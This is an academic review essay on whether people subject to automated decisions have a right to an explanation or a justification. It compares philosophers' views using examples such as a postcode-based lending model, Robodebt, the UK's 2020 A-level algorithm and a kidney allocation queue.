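Vredenburgh distinguishes three kinds of explanation. An intentional explanation gives an agent's motivating reasons. A causal explanation gives causes, which need not be anyone's reasons. In Vredenburgh's example, Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. A normative explanation gives the normative reasons in favour of an action. For a dismissed teacher, an intentional explanation might be that an official wanted to look tough on failing schools. A causal explanation might be that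 her pupils' test results pulled her score below the threshold. A normative explanation would give the reasons why a low score is a good ground for dismissing a teacher.

She decides which kinds of explanation people have a right to by asking what information each ability requires. Every ability requires knowing the relevant rules, so she calls the explanations "rule-based". Representation and accountability usually also require normative explanations. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it asked the public for comments. If it had asked only whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people wouldn't have understood the question or known what to consider. American agencies therefore have to publish the reasons for a proposed rule along with the rule.

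For Vredenburgh, agency usually requires an unusual sort of causal explanation, a general statement about what tends to bring about the outcomes that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. She distinguishes these explanations from the counterfactuals about the model that Wachter and colleagues propose. For the refused loan applicant in the one-line example, "live in postcode A" is a correct counterfactual, but moving there presumably wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay. An explanation of what helps borrowers repay, together with the bank's rule, would give the applicant a useful way to improve their chances. It would also discourage people from chasing proxies, as universities do when they build recreational facilities to rise in a ranking.

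The right mostly does not cover intentional explanations. Vredenburgh argues that people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing what moved a particular official. Her example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people debt notices for supposed overpayments of benefits. It estimated each person's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits during the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without knowing anything more about their own case.

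### Why evidence of unfairness may not be enough

One alternative is to give people evidence of wrongdoing instead of requiring institutions to explain their decisions. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. He never got an explanation. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father suspected discrimination because Behm had bipolar disorder. His father complained to the federal agency that handles employment discrimination, so this limited evidence seems to have served the same purpose as an explanation.

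But Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh thinks most applicants with the same result and no lawyer in the family would have let the matter drop. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them because of their credit score may not know that the employer used the score to judge trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful measure of it. They can't contest the decision effectively until they know why the employer thought the score relevant. This is a good argument for giving reasons to people who have been refused. It is less clear that every individual must receive them, since an agency or charity with the same information could complain on behalf of many applicants at once.

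### What the right would cost

An explanation that is simple enough for most people to understand may leave out too much to be useful, while a fuller one may be useful only to those who can hire an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would avoid this problem but would be very expensive for the institution. Vredenburgh replies that institutions need only describe their rules at a high level, and that people should have free help from experts and advocates.

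Caseworkers in welfare offices used to do this job. When Indiana piloted automated welfare decisions, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate", and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no individual could. If many applicants like Behm went to the same advocate, the advocate might discover that one test was excluding them all.

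For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on post hoc explanations, such as surrogate models with explicit rules, and calls them "both possible and cheap". That seems too optimistic, since a surrogate may be wrong about the applicant who asks for an explanation, and she accepts that a false explanation can be useless or harmful.

In the hardest cases, she makes what is owed depend on the stakes. If little is at stake, the right doesn't apply. If an institution is distributing benefits, such as places in a competition, rough explanations may be enough, because competitors need only be equally well placed. If it is imposing serious harms or distributing important entitlements, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people no opportunity to learn how to comply. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) presents her account as a pragmatic one, on which somewhat inaccurate explanations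 can suffice if the requirements become stricter as the stakes rise. The requirements can become strict enough to forbid a model altogether. Since she treats credit as an entitlement, for example, a bank might not be allowed to use a lending model whose rules nobody can describe to applicants.

### Explanations for the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. He argues that computational systems concentrate this power. For example, American courts use a program called COMPAS to help decide whether to detain people before trial, and the head of the company that makes it could affect these decisions in dozens of jurisdictions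 by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

Lazar argues that good results aren't enough to make power acceptable, because a wise and benign dictator is still a dictator. The powerful must also follow proper procedures, which he calls legitimacy, and have the right to exercise power, which he calls authority. He argues that neither is possible in secret. Citizens can't hold officials to account if they can't tell whether the officials are following the rules. To show that authority also requires openness, he imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and can't prove that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the stranger any authority over you.

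It follows that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine whether those in power are acting legitimately and with authority. An institution need not explain every decision, so long as it can do so when asked, and explaining the whole decision system will often be enough. Lazar is specific about what citizens should be able to learn:

- which rules the system applies, and whether anyone altered them to suit the software;
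- what data its developers used, and whether that data is a proper basis for the decision;
- whether the result would change if a person's race, say, were different and everything relevant stayed the same;
- whether a slightly different input, or an equally good model, would have reversed the decision;
- which people are responsible for the system, and who authorised them.

A list of Shapley shares for one applicant would answer hardly any of these questions. Pamuk has a related worry about governments. In *Beyond Transparency*, she argues that counterfactuals and transparency promise to empower individuals but make people dependent in problematic ways, and that explanations should help the public scrutinise those in power.

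Critics object that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. A patient would sensibly choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar agrees about the patient but thinks medicine is unusual, because researchers can run trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same result. These conditions often don't hold when a government or company predicts what people will do. In reply to the objection about gaming, he argues that if publishing an algorithm would let people exploit it, the institution can explain it in confidence to the public's representatives, much as an army would explain its use of AI to civilian overseers but not to the enemy.

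Lazar's argument is strongest for public bodies and for companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law. An ordinary firm exercises power only with the public's permission, and Lazar concedes that the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it. So the argument supports Bax's complaint against a city government more clearly than it does the applicant's complaint against the bank.

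### Explanations and trust

Kim and Routledge derive a right against businesses from the idea of informed consent. Carnegie Mellon University's *Businesses Have a Moral Duty to Explain How Algorithms Make Decisions* (2021) discusses their article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*. Companies usually ask people to agree before using their data, and the agreement is supposed to be informed. But a company that trains models on the data can't say in advance everything it will use them for, so some people conclude that informed consent is dead.

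Kim and Routledge think this conclusion treats consent as complete once the customer clicks "agree". In their view it is incomplete, because the customer hands over data without knowing all its later uses and so has to trust the company. Informed consent is meant to give some assurance that this trust is justified, but the assurance would mean little if the company never had to account for what it did. The reasons for requiring informed consent therefore also support a right to an explanation afterwards. If a customer let a bank monitor her account for fraud, and the bank later used the same records to refuse her a loan, the explanation it owed her would presumably have to mention that it had reused them.

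The argument covers only people who gave some kind of consent, which excludes most of those who received Australian debt notices. Lazar also doubts that consent can justify much in digital life, because consent has moral force only when people have a reasonable alternative, and because data about one person lets companies draw conclusions about others who never agreed. Kim and Routledge could reply that customers have to rely more on trust when they have less choice.

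### What the bank would have to tell the applicant

These arguments set standards for what an explanation must contain. Vredenburgh's argument would require the bank to state its rule, say what generally helps people meet it and repay, and give its reasons for counting income, payment record and postcode. Kim and Routledge's would require the bank to say how it used the applicant's data. If Lazar's standards apply to banks, the public or its representatives should also be able to find out who chose the rule and whether it treats like cases alike.

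On this view, a person's claim to an explanation doesn't depend on how well anyone scores in an experiment. Suppose that loan officers make the fewest mistakes when the explanation leaves out the postcode. The bank would have a reason to show them that version, but would still owe the applicant the full rule. Experiments can still be relevant, because Vredenburgh thinks an explanation is no use to people who can't understand it. If a study showed that most applicants misread the bank's letter, the bank would have to rewrite it or provide an adviser. A simpler letter that left out the reasons wouldn't satisfy the applicant's claim.

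### Whether a right is the best remedy

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. They consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (the idea that the state must justify its actions in terms all reasonable citizens could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision system. They argue that these rights are superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what people want from them. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjust decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

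The objection bears directly on Vredenburgh's second condition, that a right must protect the interest better than the alternatives. An earlier paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), gives some practical reasons to think a right to explanation doesn't meet this condition. Such a right leaves it to individuals to challenge bad decisions, although few people had ever used their existing right to request the data that organisations hold on them. Even those who get an explanation may be unable to tell from it that a system is biased. Any remedy will often come too late for them, and it would be better if the system had worked properly in the first place.

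Free experts would partly answer this objection, because they could collect many people's explanations and look for patterns, and *Enslaving the Algorithm* itself suggests that many explanations together might reveal more than a single explanation does. Vredenburgh also agrees that explanations aren't always the answer. They don't help someone who can't appeal, and where good jobs are scarce, creating more of them may be better than explaining the rules for getting one.

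The claim about rarity is less convincing. If only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjust, an institution can't know in advance which decisions it needs to explain. Defendants have a right to hear the evidence against them even though most of it may be sound. Still, explaining every decision costs money, and regular audits might find more injustices for the same amount. A defender of the right to an explanation can't rule this out by argument alone, and it may well be true of some systems.

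Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. This objection has little force against Vredenburgh, whose right also applies to human bureaucracies. However, she may have to accept that the right covers a great many decisions made without an algorithm.

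### Whether a system can supply the reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts the moral motives for wanting explanations but doubts that automated systems can satisfy them. She says people want explanations to check decisions for fairness, protect their autonomy and detect wider social harms. Each purpose calls for an explanation that identifies what made a difference to the decision, in enough detail for that purpose.

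Taylor imagines that a lender refuses her a mortgage and tells her that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. This may be enough if she only wants to know what to change, but to judge whether the lender was fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. It might be a sign that people use credit responsibly, or it might merely correlate with wealth, in which case the lender is favouring the rich. So she needs a reason, but she thinks asking an automated system for one may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained on you. Even explanations that only identify what made the difference may be unavailable for complex models, and getting the reasons as well would require banks, hospitals and governments to accept far more scrutiny than anyone applied to bank managers.

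Finding what made the difference to a decision seems manageable for lenders, who can rerun the model with a different loan history. It is much harder when the inputs are pixels, or when thousands of inputs each have a small effect. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) holds that an algorithm's complexity doesn't automatically prevent a meaningful explanation.

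Vredenburgh has a good reply about reasons, because her right is a claim against the people who run an institution. The lender chose to use the model and can say why it considers loan history an acceptable basis for refusing mortgages. If nobody picked that feature and the model gave it weight only because it predicted repayment in past data, the lender can say so, and then has to defend relying on it. Taylor considers whether a system could have reasons "by proxy" through its owner, and objects that owners usually keep those reasons secret. But a right to explanation would forbid such secrecy, so the secrecy can hardly show that there is no such right. A lender might not know whether loan history is standing in for wealth. It would then need to study its data, which fits Vredenburgh's remark that producing causal explanations means doing social science.

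Taylor recommends judging opaque systems by their outcomes instead. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to condemn it, whatever the reasons behind its decisions. This is a sensible way to detect patterns of unfairness, and regulators can do it without the lender's cooperation if they can get the data. It helps individuals much less. An audit might find that the bank treats rich and poor alike, but the applicant would still not know that it refused her because her file contained someone else's missed payment. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect autonomy.

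### Criteria that nobody can state in advance

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, direct their objection at informed self-advocacy itself. They argue that an explanation is useful for this purpose only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning someone else can check it. A decision-maker can easily meet these requirements and still decide accurately when the criteria are fixed beforehand. For example, a benefits office that pays anyone below a certain income can apply its rule perfectly and explain it fully.

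Other decisions are open-ended, and the decision-maker has to discover what matters. An employer filling a new kind of post might be unable to list the qualities it requires, and might recognise a promising candidate without being able to prove why. If the employer may use only criteria that it can state and others can check, it will have to ignore some of what it has noticed and will choose worse candidates. Cordasco and Véliz find this conflict between checkable criteria and good choices in human decisions, and a structurally similar one in AI systems. They conclude that an interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to what they call "thick", or fuller, explanations. Institutions sometimes owe such explanations anyway, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

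Vredenburgh could accept much of this. She doesn't ask for a detailed account of each decision, and she tolerates rough explanations when an institution distributes benefits, as most employers do when they hire. Entitlements such as welfare payments usually have established criteria. If the criteria for a job are still unknown, candidates can't plan around them whatever the employer says, so there is less for an explanation to protect.

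The two positions differ on decisions that seriously harm people and rest on criteria nobody can fully state. IMPACT may be an example, because it is hard to specify what makes a good teacher, and a teacher could lose their job over a low score. Vredenburgh's principles would forbid the city to dismiss teachers using a model that gave them no chance to learn what was required of them, even if a model with simpler rules identified weak teachers less accurately. Pupils would bear some of the harm from that loss of accuracy, and whether they could reasonably reject it depends partly on how large the loss is. Cordasco and Véliz could still say that the city owed the teachers an explanation, but they would have to base this on fairness, trust or the law.

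## The view that decisions need justification more than explanation

A city may be able to say whether it was right to dismiss a teacher even if nobody can work out why a complex model gave her a low score. Some philosophers and lawyers think that whether the dismissal was right matters more than why the model gave that score. Babic and colleagues argue that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification more than a right to an explanation. A justification here is an account of why a decision or a decision system is acceptable.

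Babic and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between motivating and normative reasons. An effective explanation has to give the motivating reason. They think LIME and SHAP, which people use to find this reason, can't identify it because each only approximates a model whose inner workings remain hidden. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without looking inside the model.

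Proponents of this view use two examples to show that understanding a process differs from trusting it. Patients have trusted paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Their trust rests on clinical trials and on the agencies that approve drugs. The second example is a hypothetical algorithm, simple and fully published, that allocates donated organs on accepted medical grounds but cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this algorithm, but learning how it worked would make them trust it less.

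A weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a doctor who doesn't know how a drug works can still explain why she prescribed it, as Buijsman (2023) points out about a similar argument in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* A model that recommends treatments does part of the doctor's job, so we might expect an explanation of its recommendations too. Babic and colleagues could answer that the doctor is giving a justification, since she offers evidence that the drug works.

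### What an appeals court reviews

The main analogy for this view comes from the law. In American federal courts, an appeals judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors serious enough to justify reversing the decision or ordering a new trial. She reviews the reasons in his written opinion and doesn't investigate what moved him, even if he is a former prosecutor who tends to side with the police. Even he may be unable to know his real motives.

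Babic and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands. The quality of her interpretation depends on things like whether wetlands connect to rivers and what the drafters intended, not on whether she privately wants to protect wetlands. They think the quality of the reasons for an automated decision likewise doesn't depend on what went on inside the model. It is also fine for people to produce these reasons after the fact, because a justification doesn't claim to report what caused the decision.

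A trial judge, however, writes an opinion and is supposed to decide on the grounds it contains. When a bank uses a model to decide on a loan, it has to write the justification afterwards and can pick whichever reasons look best. The paper also concedes in a footnote that an appeals judge would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. Courts evidently do care about motives, and decline to examine them only because they presume that judges act properly. It isn't obvious that a model trained on past lending data deserves the same presumption.

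### The charges against post hoc explanation

Babic and Cohen (2023) had already argued at length against LIME and SHAP in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They object that the explanations are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. They argue that the explanations therefore often can't guide people's plans, reveal the actual grounds of a decision or help anyone decide whom to blame.

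They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that selects students by undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On invented data for 150 applicants, a simple linear formula makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The network separates successful from unsuccessful applicants with a curve. To explain the network's decisions, the school fits a straight line to the curve near the average applicant, whose LSAT score is about 165. The line is accurate there but far off elsewhere. An applicant with an LSAT score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4.

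LIME would fit a new line for her, but Babic and Cohen object that the school would then be giving two applicants different formulas, each of which gets the other applicant's result wrong. If the applicants compare formulas, they will conclude that the school misled at least one of them. Babic and Cohen call such explanations insincere by design, though they say they don't attribute intentions to software.

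In their other example, a judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the court clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone the judge released had a high-school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. But the clerk has no evidence that the judge cared about diplomas. The pattern might be a coincidence, as it would be if everyone released had been wearing a blue T-shirt. The prisoner may spend months studying for nothing, and campaigners may attack a policy that the judge never had.

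But LIME, unlike the clerk, runs altered cases through the model. A clerk who could ask the judge how she would have treated this prisoner with a diploma, or in a different shirt, would soon discard the wrong theory. The school can also honestly give applicants different formulas if it says that each one holds only for people very like the applicant. In the loan example, the bank can rerun its model and establish that postcode made the difference. So the claim that post hoc methods can never reveal what produced a decision seems too strong. It is a stronger objection to approximations of large models, which applicants usually can't check.

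Babic and Cohen also write that the clerk should have said he doesn't know why the judge decided as she did, but that her decision is defensible on several grounds and that a diploma might have helped. This answer is close to the later proposal, since it offers a justification without presenting it as the judge's motive.

### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues apply their view to an automated system that ranks patients for scarce donor kidneys. A patient named Tom asks why he is low in the queue. They say a list of feature weights wouldn't answer him, because the software that computes the weights doesn't track moral considerations. They would look instead at how much Tom needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. They might also hold that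 race or religion must never count, whatever the consequences.

They then imagine an extreme case, a queue of 100 patients. The first 50 places go to White patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's position, though they consider that if a lottery had set the order, someone might defend the result because the procedure was neutral.

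The lottery defence depends on a fact about how the system works. A fair lottery would put all the White patients first with probability

$$1\Big/\binom{100}{50} \approx 10^{-29}$$

so nobody should believe that there was a lottery without strong evidence about the process. More generally, anyone who justifies a decision by its procedure has to know what the procedure was.

A more ordinary defence is that treating the sickest patients first would produce exactly this order. The authors treat that rule as a reasonable starting point when they discuss a flu outbreak. Critics could reply that young, healthy patients would gain more years from a transplant. But the order alone doesn't show whether a model ranks patients by sickness or by race, and most people would think this difference matters a great deal.

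Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should appeal to the process, the outcomes or both, and expect the answer to vary. Drawing lots might be an acceptable way to allocate scarce vaccines in an emergency but not, ordinarily, organs. They also leave open when institutions must give justifications. Nobody needs one for every automated trade on a stock exchange. A patient who can't get scarce treatment probably has a claim to one. In cases between these, people might have to apply for a justification, as they do for an appeal.

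Proponents of this view think people, rather than software, should write the justifications, since data about what most people believe can't settle what is right. A justification requires the decision-maker to make a claim that others can challenge. Giving one also shows respect for the person who loses out, even if it changes nothing else. Proponents admit that institutions could use justifications merely to placate people, and say this would be a poor reason for requiring them.

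### Who must justify what to whom

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, start from accountability. One party is accountable to another if it must justify its conduct to the other and may face a penalty when the other finds the justification inadequate. They value accountability partly because it makes institutions more careful, but mainly because giving and receiving justifications is part of what it means for citizens to govern themselves. A king who fears rebellion may rule carefully, but he doesn't have to justify his conduct to his subjects.

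On this view, the kind of explanation an institution should provide depends on who has to justify what to whom. Suppose you wake up in hospital after a car crash and ask why you crashed. An investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel and the molecules in the bodywork. The report may be true, but you wanted Ford to justify how a wheel could come off a car it had serviced a month before.

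Gillis and Simons think that technical explanations of models often fail to justify the choices behind them, and that this can suit powerful companies. They imagine a Facebook tool that lets users change their recorded sex, location or interests and see how their News Feed changes. Users might feel that the company had explained itself, but they still wouldn't know why it chose to promote posts that attract engagement, or how it defined engagement.

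They therefore want institutions to justify their design choices to regulators who have expertise and the power to act. A regulator should be able to ask a bank, for example:

- What is the decision procedure for, and which company policies constrain it?
- What did the bank train the model to predict, and why that?
- Where did the training data come from, and who labelled it?
- Which features did the bank include or leave out, and why?
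- How do staff and software interact, and how does this affect the overall results?

To answer these questions, the bank would have to defend its use of postcode to someone who could order it to stop. Gillis and Simons see less promise in relying on individual applicants, and cite research showing that people struggle with even simple disclosures. But much of that research concerns consumer products, so it is only indirect evidence about people who want to challenge a decision. Gillis and Simons also accept that regulators and other bodies set up to hold institutions to account may make abuses look legitimate, but they set this problem aside.

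In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. As Pamuk describes the distinction, a model is inscrutable if its rules are too many or too complex for people to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. A technical explanation may help people follow the rules without showing them why the rules make sense.

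A rule can make intuitive sense and still be unjustified, though. Many people would find it natural for a bank to lend more readily in a prosperous neighbourhood. That doesn't show that its residents repay more reliably than other people with the same income, or that it is fair to favour them if they do. A rule that seems odd may also have good evidence behind it. Gillis and Simons cite Selbst and Barocas for the view that what matters is why the rules are what they are, which nobody can learn from the rules alone.

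### Justification to the public

Pamuk examines how different explanations of government decisions change the balance of power between officials, experts and citizens. She agrees that a correct counterfactual increases what a person can do, since someone who learns that more savings would have secured a residence permit knows what to aim for. But they still don't know why savings count or whether the procedure is reliable, so they have to take the advice on authority. There are usually several ways to reverse a decision, and whoever selects the one to report can steer people's lives. If officials select what they think is best for the person, they are being paternalistic. If the software selects the smallest change, or selects at random, nobody has considered the person's interests.

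Her most worrying example is child protection. Parents might learn that to keep their child they must give up alcohol, start mental health treatment or move house, without learning how any of this relates to the risk to the child. With so much at stake, they would have little choice but to comply. Human officials set such conditions too, but parents can question and argue with them. Parents who comply also make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

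This is a good argument against giving people only a counterfactual, but a weaker one against giving them a counterfactual at all, because parents who received no advice would depend just as much on the system and have fewer ways to get their child back.

Pamuk thinks publishing technical details has a different drawback, which is that citizens need experts to interpret them, and those experts often come from the companies that build the systems. She discusses a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores the risk to children reported to the county. The county was unusually open, publishing data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, while others found disparities in its predictions, which staff had mitigated because they distrusted the predictions.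 According to Pamuk, the debate remained largely academic, and county officials never publicly justified their choices to the families most affected.

In her view, governments owe a system-level justification. Officials should say why they set the system up to pursue a particular goal, how its developers trained it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. She compares adopting such a system to passing a new budget. Both create winners and losers, so checking that officials followed existing law isn't enough. Citizens should decide what counts as fair through politics, including legislative hearings, public consultations and protests, while courts continue to protect individual rights.

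The UK's A-level results of 2020 are her clearest case. The government had cancelled these school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator used an algorithm to assign grades. It combined each school's past grades, each student's rank within the school, and past exam results in the subject. As a rough example, suppose ten students take a subject at a school where one in ten usually gets an A and four in ten get a B. Leaving aside any adjustment for past results, the top-ranked student gets the A and the next four get Bs, so the second-ranked student can't get an A however good she is. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most.

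Pamuk compares what different explanations would have achieved:

| Explanation | What it would have offered |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Advice to raise one's rank or school grades, which asks most of the students whom the system treated worst |
| Technical disclosure | The fact that school size mattered, but not whether this was a flaw or a useful pattern |
| System-level justification | The government's aims of limiting grade inflation and preserving past averages, and how they led to the results |

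The government did state its aims, and she thinks this let the public trace the unequal results back to particular choices. Protests followed, and the head of the regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. She adds that the algorithm broke no law. It had proper authorisation, followed rules and didn't discriminate by race, sex or any other protected category, so she thinks it would have passed Lazar's tests of legitimacy. That is debatable, because Lazar also asks whether the data is a proper basis for the decision, and other students' past grades are a doubtful basis for grading someone.

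The case shows that a lawful system can still be politically indefensible. It is weaker evidence that system-level justifications work for opaque models, since, as Pamuk acknowledges, the A-level algorithm used no machine learning. The harm was also easy to see, because hundreds of thousands of students got their results at the same time and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, whereas people refused by a bank rarely meet one another.

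The two accounts also differ over the final standard for whether a decision is justified. For Pamuk, citizens settle that standard politically. Babic and colleagues deny that majority support can make something right, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it. If most voters were happy for banks to favour postcode A, Pamuk's process might allow the practice, but Babic and colleagues could still call it unjustified.

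### Whether a justification can miss the real ground

The bank in the loan example could justify its refusal by saying that people with low incomes and missed payments often fail to repay. That is an acceptable ground if true. Yet the model approves an otherwise identical neighbour in postcode A, so low income and missed payments are not enough for a refusal.

Babic and Cohen discuss Gillian Hadfield's view, which would let a bank that doesn't know what drove its model give any legitimate reason that fits the facts. In 2023 they rejected it with an analogy. Someone turns you down for a second date, saying it is because you are under six feet tall, but a month later is dating a man who is five foot eight. That person couldn't defend what they told you by saying that height is a permissible reason, even though it wasn't the reason in your case. The bank that approves the neighbour in postcode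 A is in much the same position.

The charge of insincerity does not apply to the 2026 paper's view if the bank tells the applicant that the refusal is defensible, without claiming that income and missed payments produced it. The bank would not then be deceiving the applicant, but it would still be treating the neighbour better than the applicant.

Justifying refusals one at a time will never expose this. The model refuses only people who have a low income, missed payments or both, so the bank can give an acceptable reason for every refusal. A reviewer could read all the refusal letters and find nothing wrong.

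The best reply is to audit outcomes across groups. Babic and colleagues can ask for this because they define justifiability in terms of how benefits and harms are distributed, which includes the approvals. Gillis and Simons likewise say that people can detect bias only by analysing a procedure's decisions in aggregate. Suppose the bank has 800 applicants, 100 of each possible kind. An auditor who saw only the applications and the results would find these approval rates:

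| Applicants | In postcode A | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 100% | 100% |
| High income, missed payments | 100% | 0% |
| Low income, clean record | 100% | 0% |
| Low income, missed payments | 100% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 25% |

The overall gap might have had an innocent cause, such as higher incomes in postcode A. Comparing people with the same income and payment record rules this out. The bank would then have to defend its use of postcode, and "low income and missed payments" would no longer be an adequate justification.

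A justification can expose a hidden ground for a decision without anyone looking inside the model. But the auditor exposes it by finding out that postcode made the difference, which a good explanation of the model would also have revealed. So the view still requires knowledge of what the model responds to, even though it doesn't require an explanation addressed to each applicant.

An auditor may also compare the wrong groups. Suppose that half of the 800 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, that the minority makes up 40% of applicants in postcode A and 60% elsewhere, and that incomes and payment records are the same in both groups. An auditor who compared only the two groups would find that the bank approves 70% of the majority and 55% of the minority. This gap is worrying but much smaller than the one between postcodes, and it doesn't show that addresses matter. With hundreds of inputs,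 nobody can compare every combination. In Tom's queue, where race, age and health coincide perfectly, no comparison of outcomes could separate their effects. Someone would have to run the model on an invented patient, such as a White 25-year-old in good health, and that is a post hoc method.

Babic and colleagues imagine hospitals that treat the sickest flu patients first and then find that they refuse Black patients four times as often as White patients. The rule may still be justified if White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if doctors are failing to detect illness in Black patients. The hospitals therefore have to know why the gap arose before they can say whether the rule is still justified, though the answer may lie in how they measure sickness rather than in the model.

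### If the acceptable grounds are known in advance

A bank could try to prevent hidden grounds by giving the model only inputs the bank is prepared to defend. But Robbins argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that if we already know which considerations are acceptable, we could write them into an ordinary, transparent program and would not need machine learning. Without that knowledge, he argues, an explanation would not help us. He also holds that decisions need explaining, rather than the people or systems that make them, and only when the decisions could do harm.

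Babic and colleagues welcome his focus on the decision but reject the dilemma, because people can know which considerations should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might decide to consider only grades and test scores but still need a model to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

Buijsman instead argues that people can often judge reasons without being able to write down the rules. We can tell whether someone drives well, or has recognised a cat for the right reasons, though nobody has stated complete rules for either. His answer covers images and other data for which nobody could list the acceptable considerations beforehand, while the reply about weights works best for tables with named columns.

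If these replies are right, restricting the inputs is a reasonable precaution and still leaves the model something to learn. Audits are still needed, though. Gillis and Simons warn that removing a protected trait such as race is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent discrimination. Deleting postcode from the one-line model would leave a rule that treats people on both sides of the boundary alike. But a larger model might also have each applicant's branch as an input, and could use that in place of the postcode.

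## The view that the purpose sets the standard and experiments test it

A single explanation of a bank's lending model is unlikely to suit the bank's risk officers, rejected applicants and regulators. Several philosophers conclude that nobody can judge an explanation without knowing who needs it and what for. On this view, choosing the purpose is a normative matter, but whether an explanation serves that purpose is a factual question that experiments can help answer.

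In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues for starting with the audience. Science students can eventually master the experts' explanations, but a doctor or parole officer who uses a model will never know as much about it as a computer scientist does. Researchers who forget this end up building explanations for themselves. Páez therefore makes the audience's understanding the goal, and thinks that even a partly false account can sometimes help them reach it.

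### Different questions for different people

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that no system is opaque in itself. It is opaque to a particular person who lacks the knowledge they need. He matches the people involved with a lending model to four questions, which he takes from the vision scientist David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science:

- What does the system do? A bank teller who enters applications needs to know, for example, that dates of birth start with the year.
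- Why does it do that? The answer concerns the links between people's circumstances and their repayments that the model has picked up. This is the main question for the employee who decides on the loan, for the applicant, and for a regulator who suspects that the model treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk.
- How does it do it? Developers need to know this to fix the model. They might find that it has learned a category that roughly corresponds to "foolhardy" and includes people who once fell for a Ponzi scheme.
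- Where does it do it? This matters to the engineers who maintain the hardware, and sometimes to people who care which country holds their data.

Many people can therefore get the explanation they need without anyone looking inside the model. Zednik tells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise the weather. A commander who saw an image with the clouds highlighted would know not to rely on the network, whatever its internal calculations were. But highlighting works only if the highlighted parts look like something people recognise, and he accepts that models often use patterns that don't.

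The framework isn't specific enough for the refused loan. It assigns the same question to the bank's employee, the applicant and the regulator, although they want the answer for different reasons. It also relies on moral claims that a list of roles can't support. Zednik thinks applicants should learn which factors counted but not how the model represents and combines them, partly because applicants own their data while the company owns the processes. Lazar, who thinks citizens should be able to learn whether an equally good model would have reversed a decision, would presumably not treat ownership as decisive.

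### Working backwards from a goal

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) says that we need to settle the goal of an explanation as well as its topic and recipient. He argues that people ought to use a method if and only if it furthers their end. Knowing the recipient's role isn't enough to choose a method, because the same person can need different explanations. A loan applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank refused her and how the model works internally.

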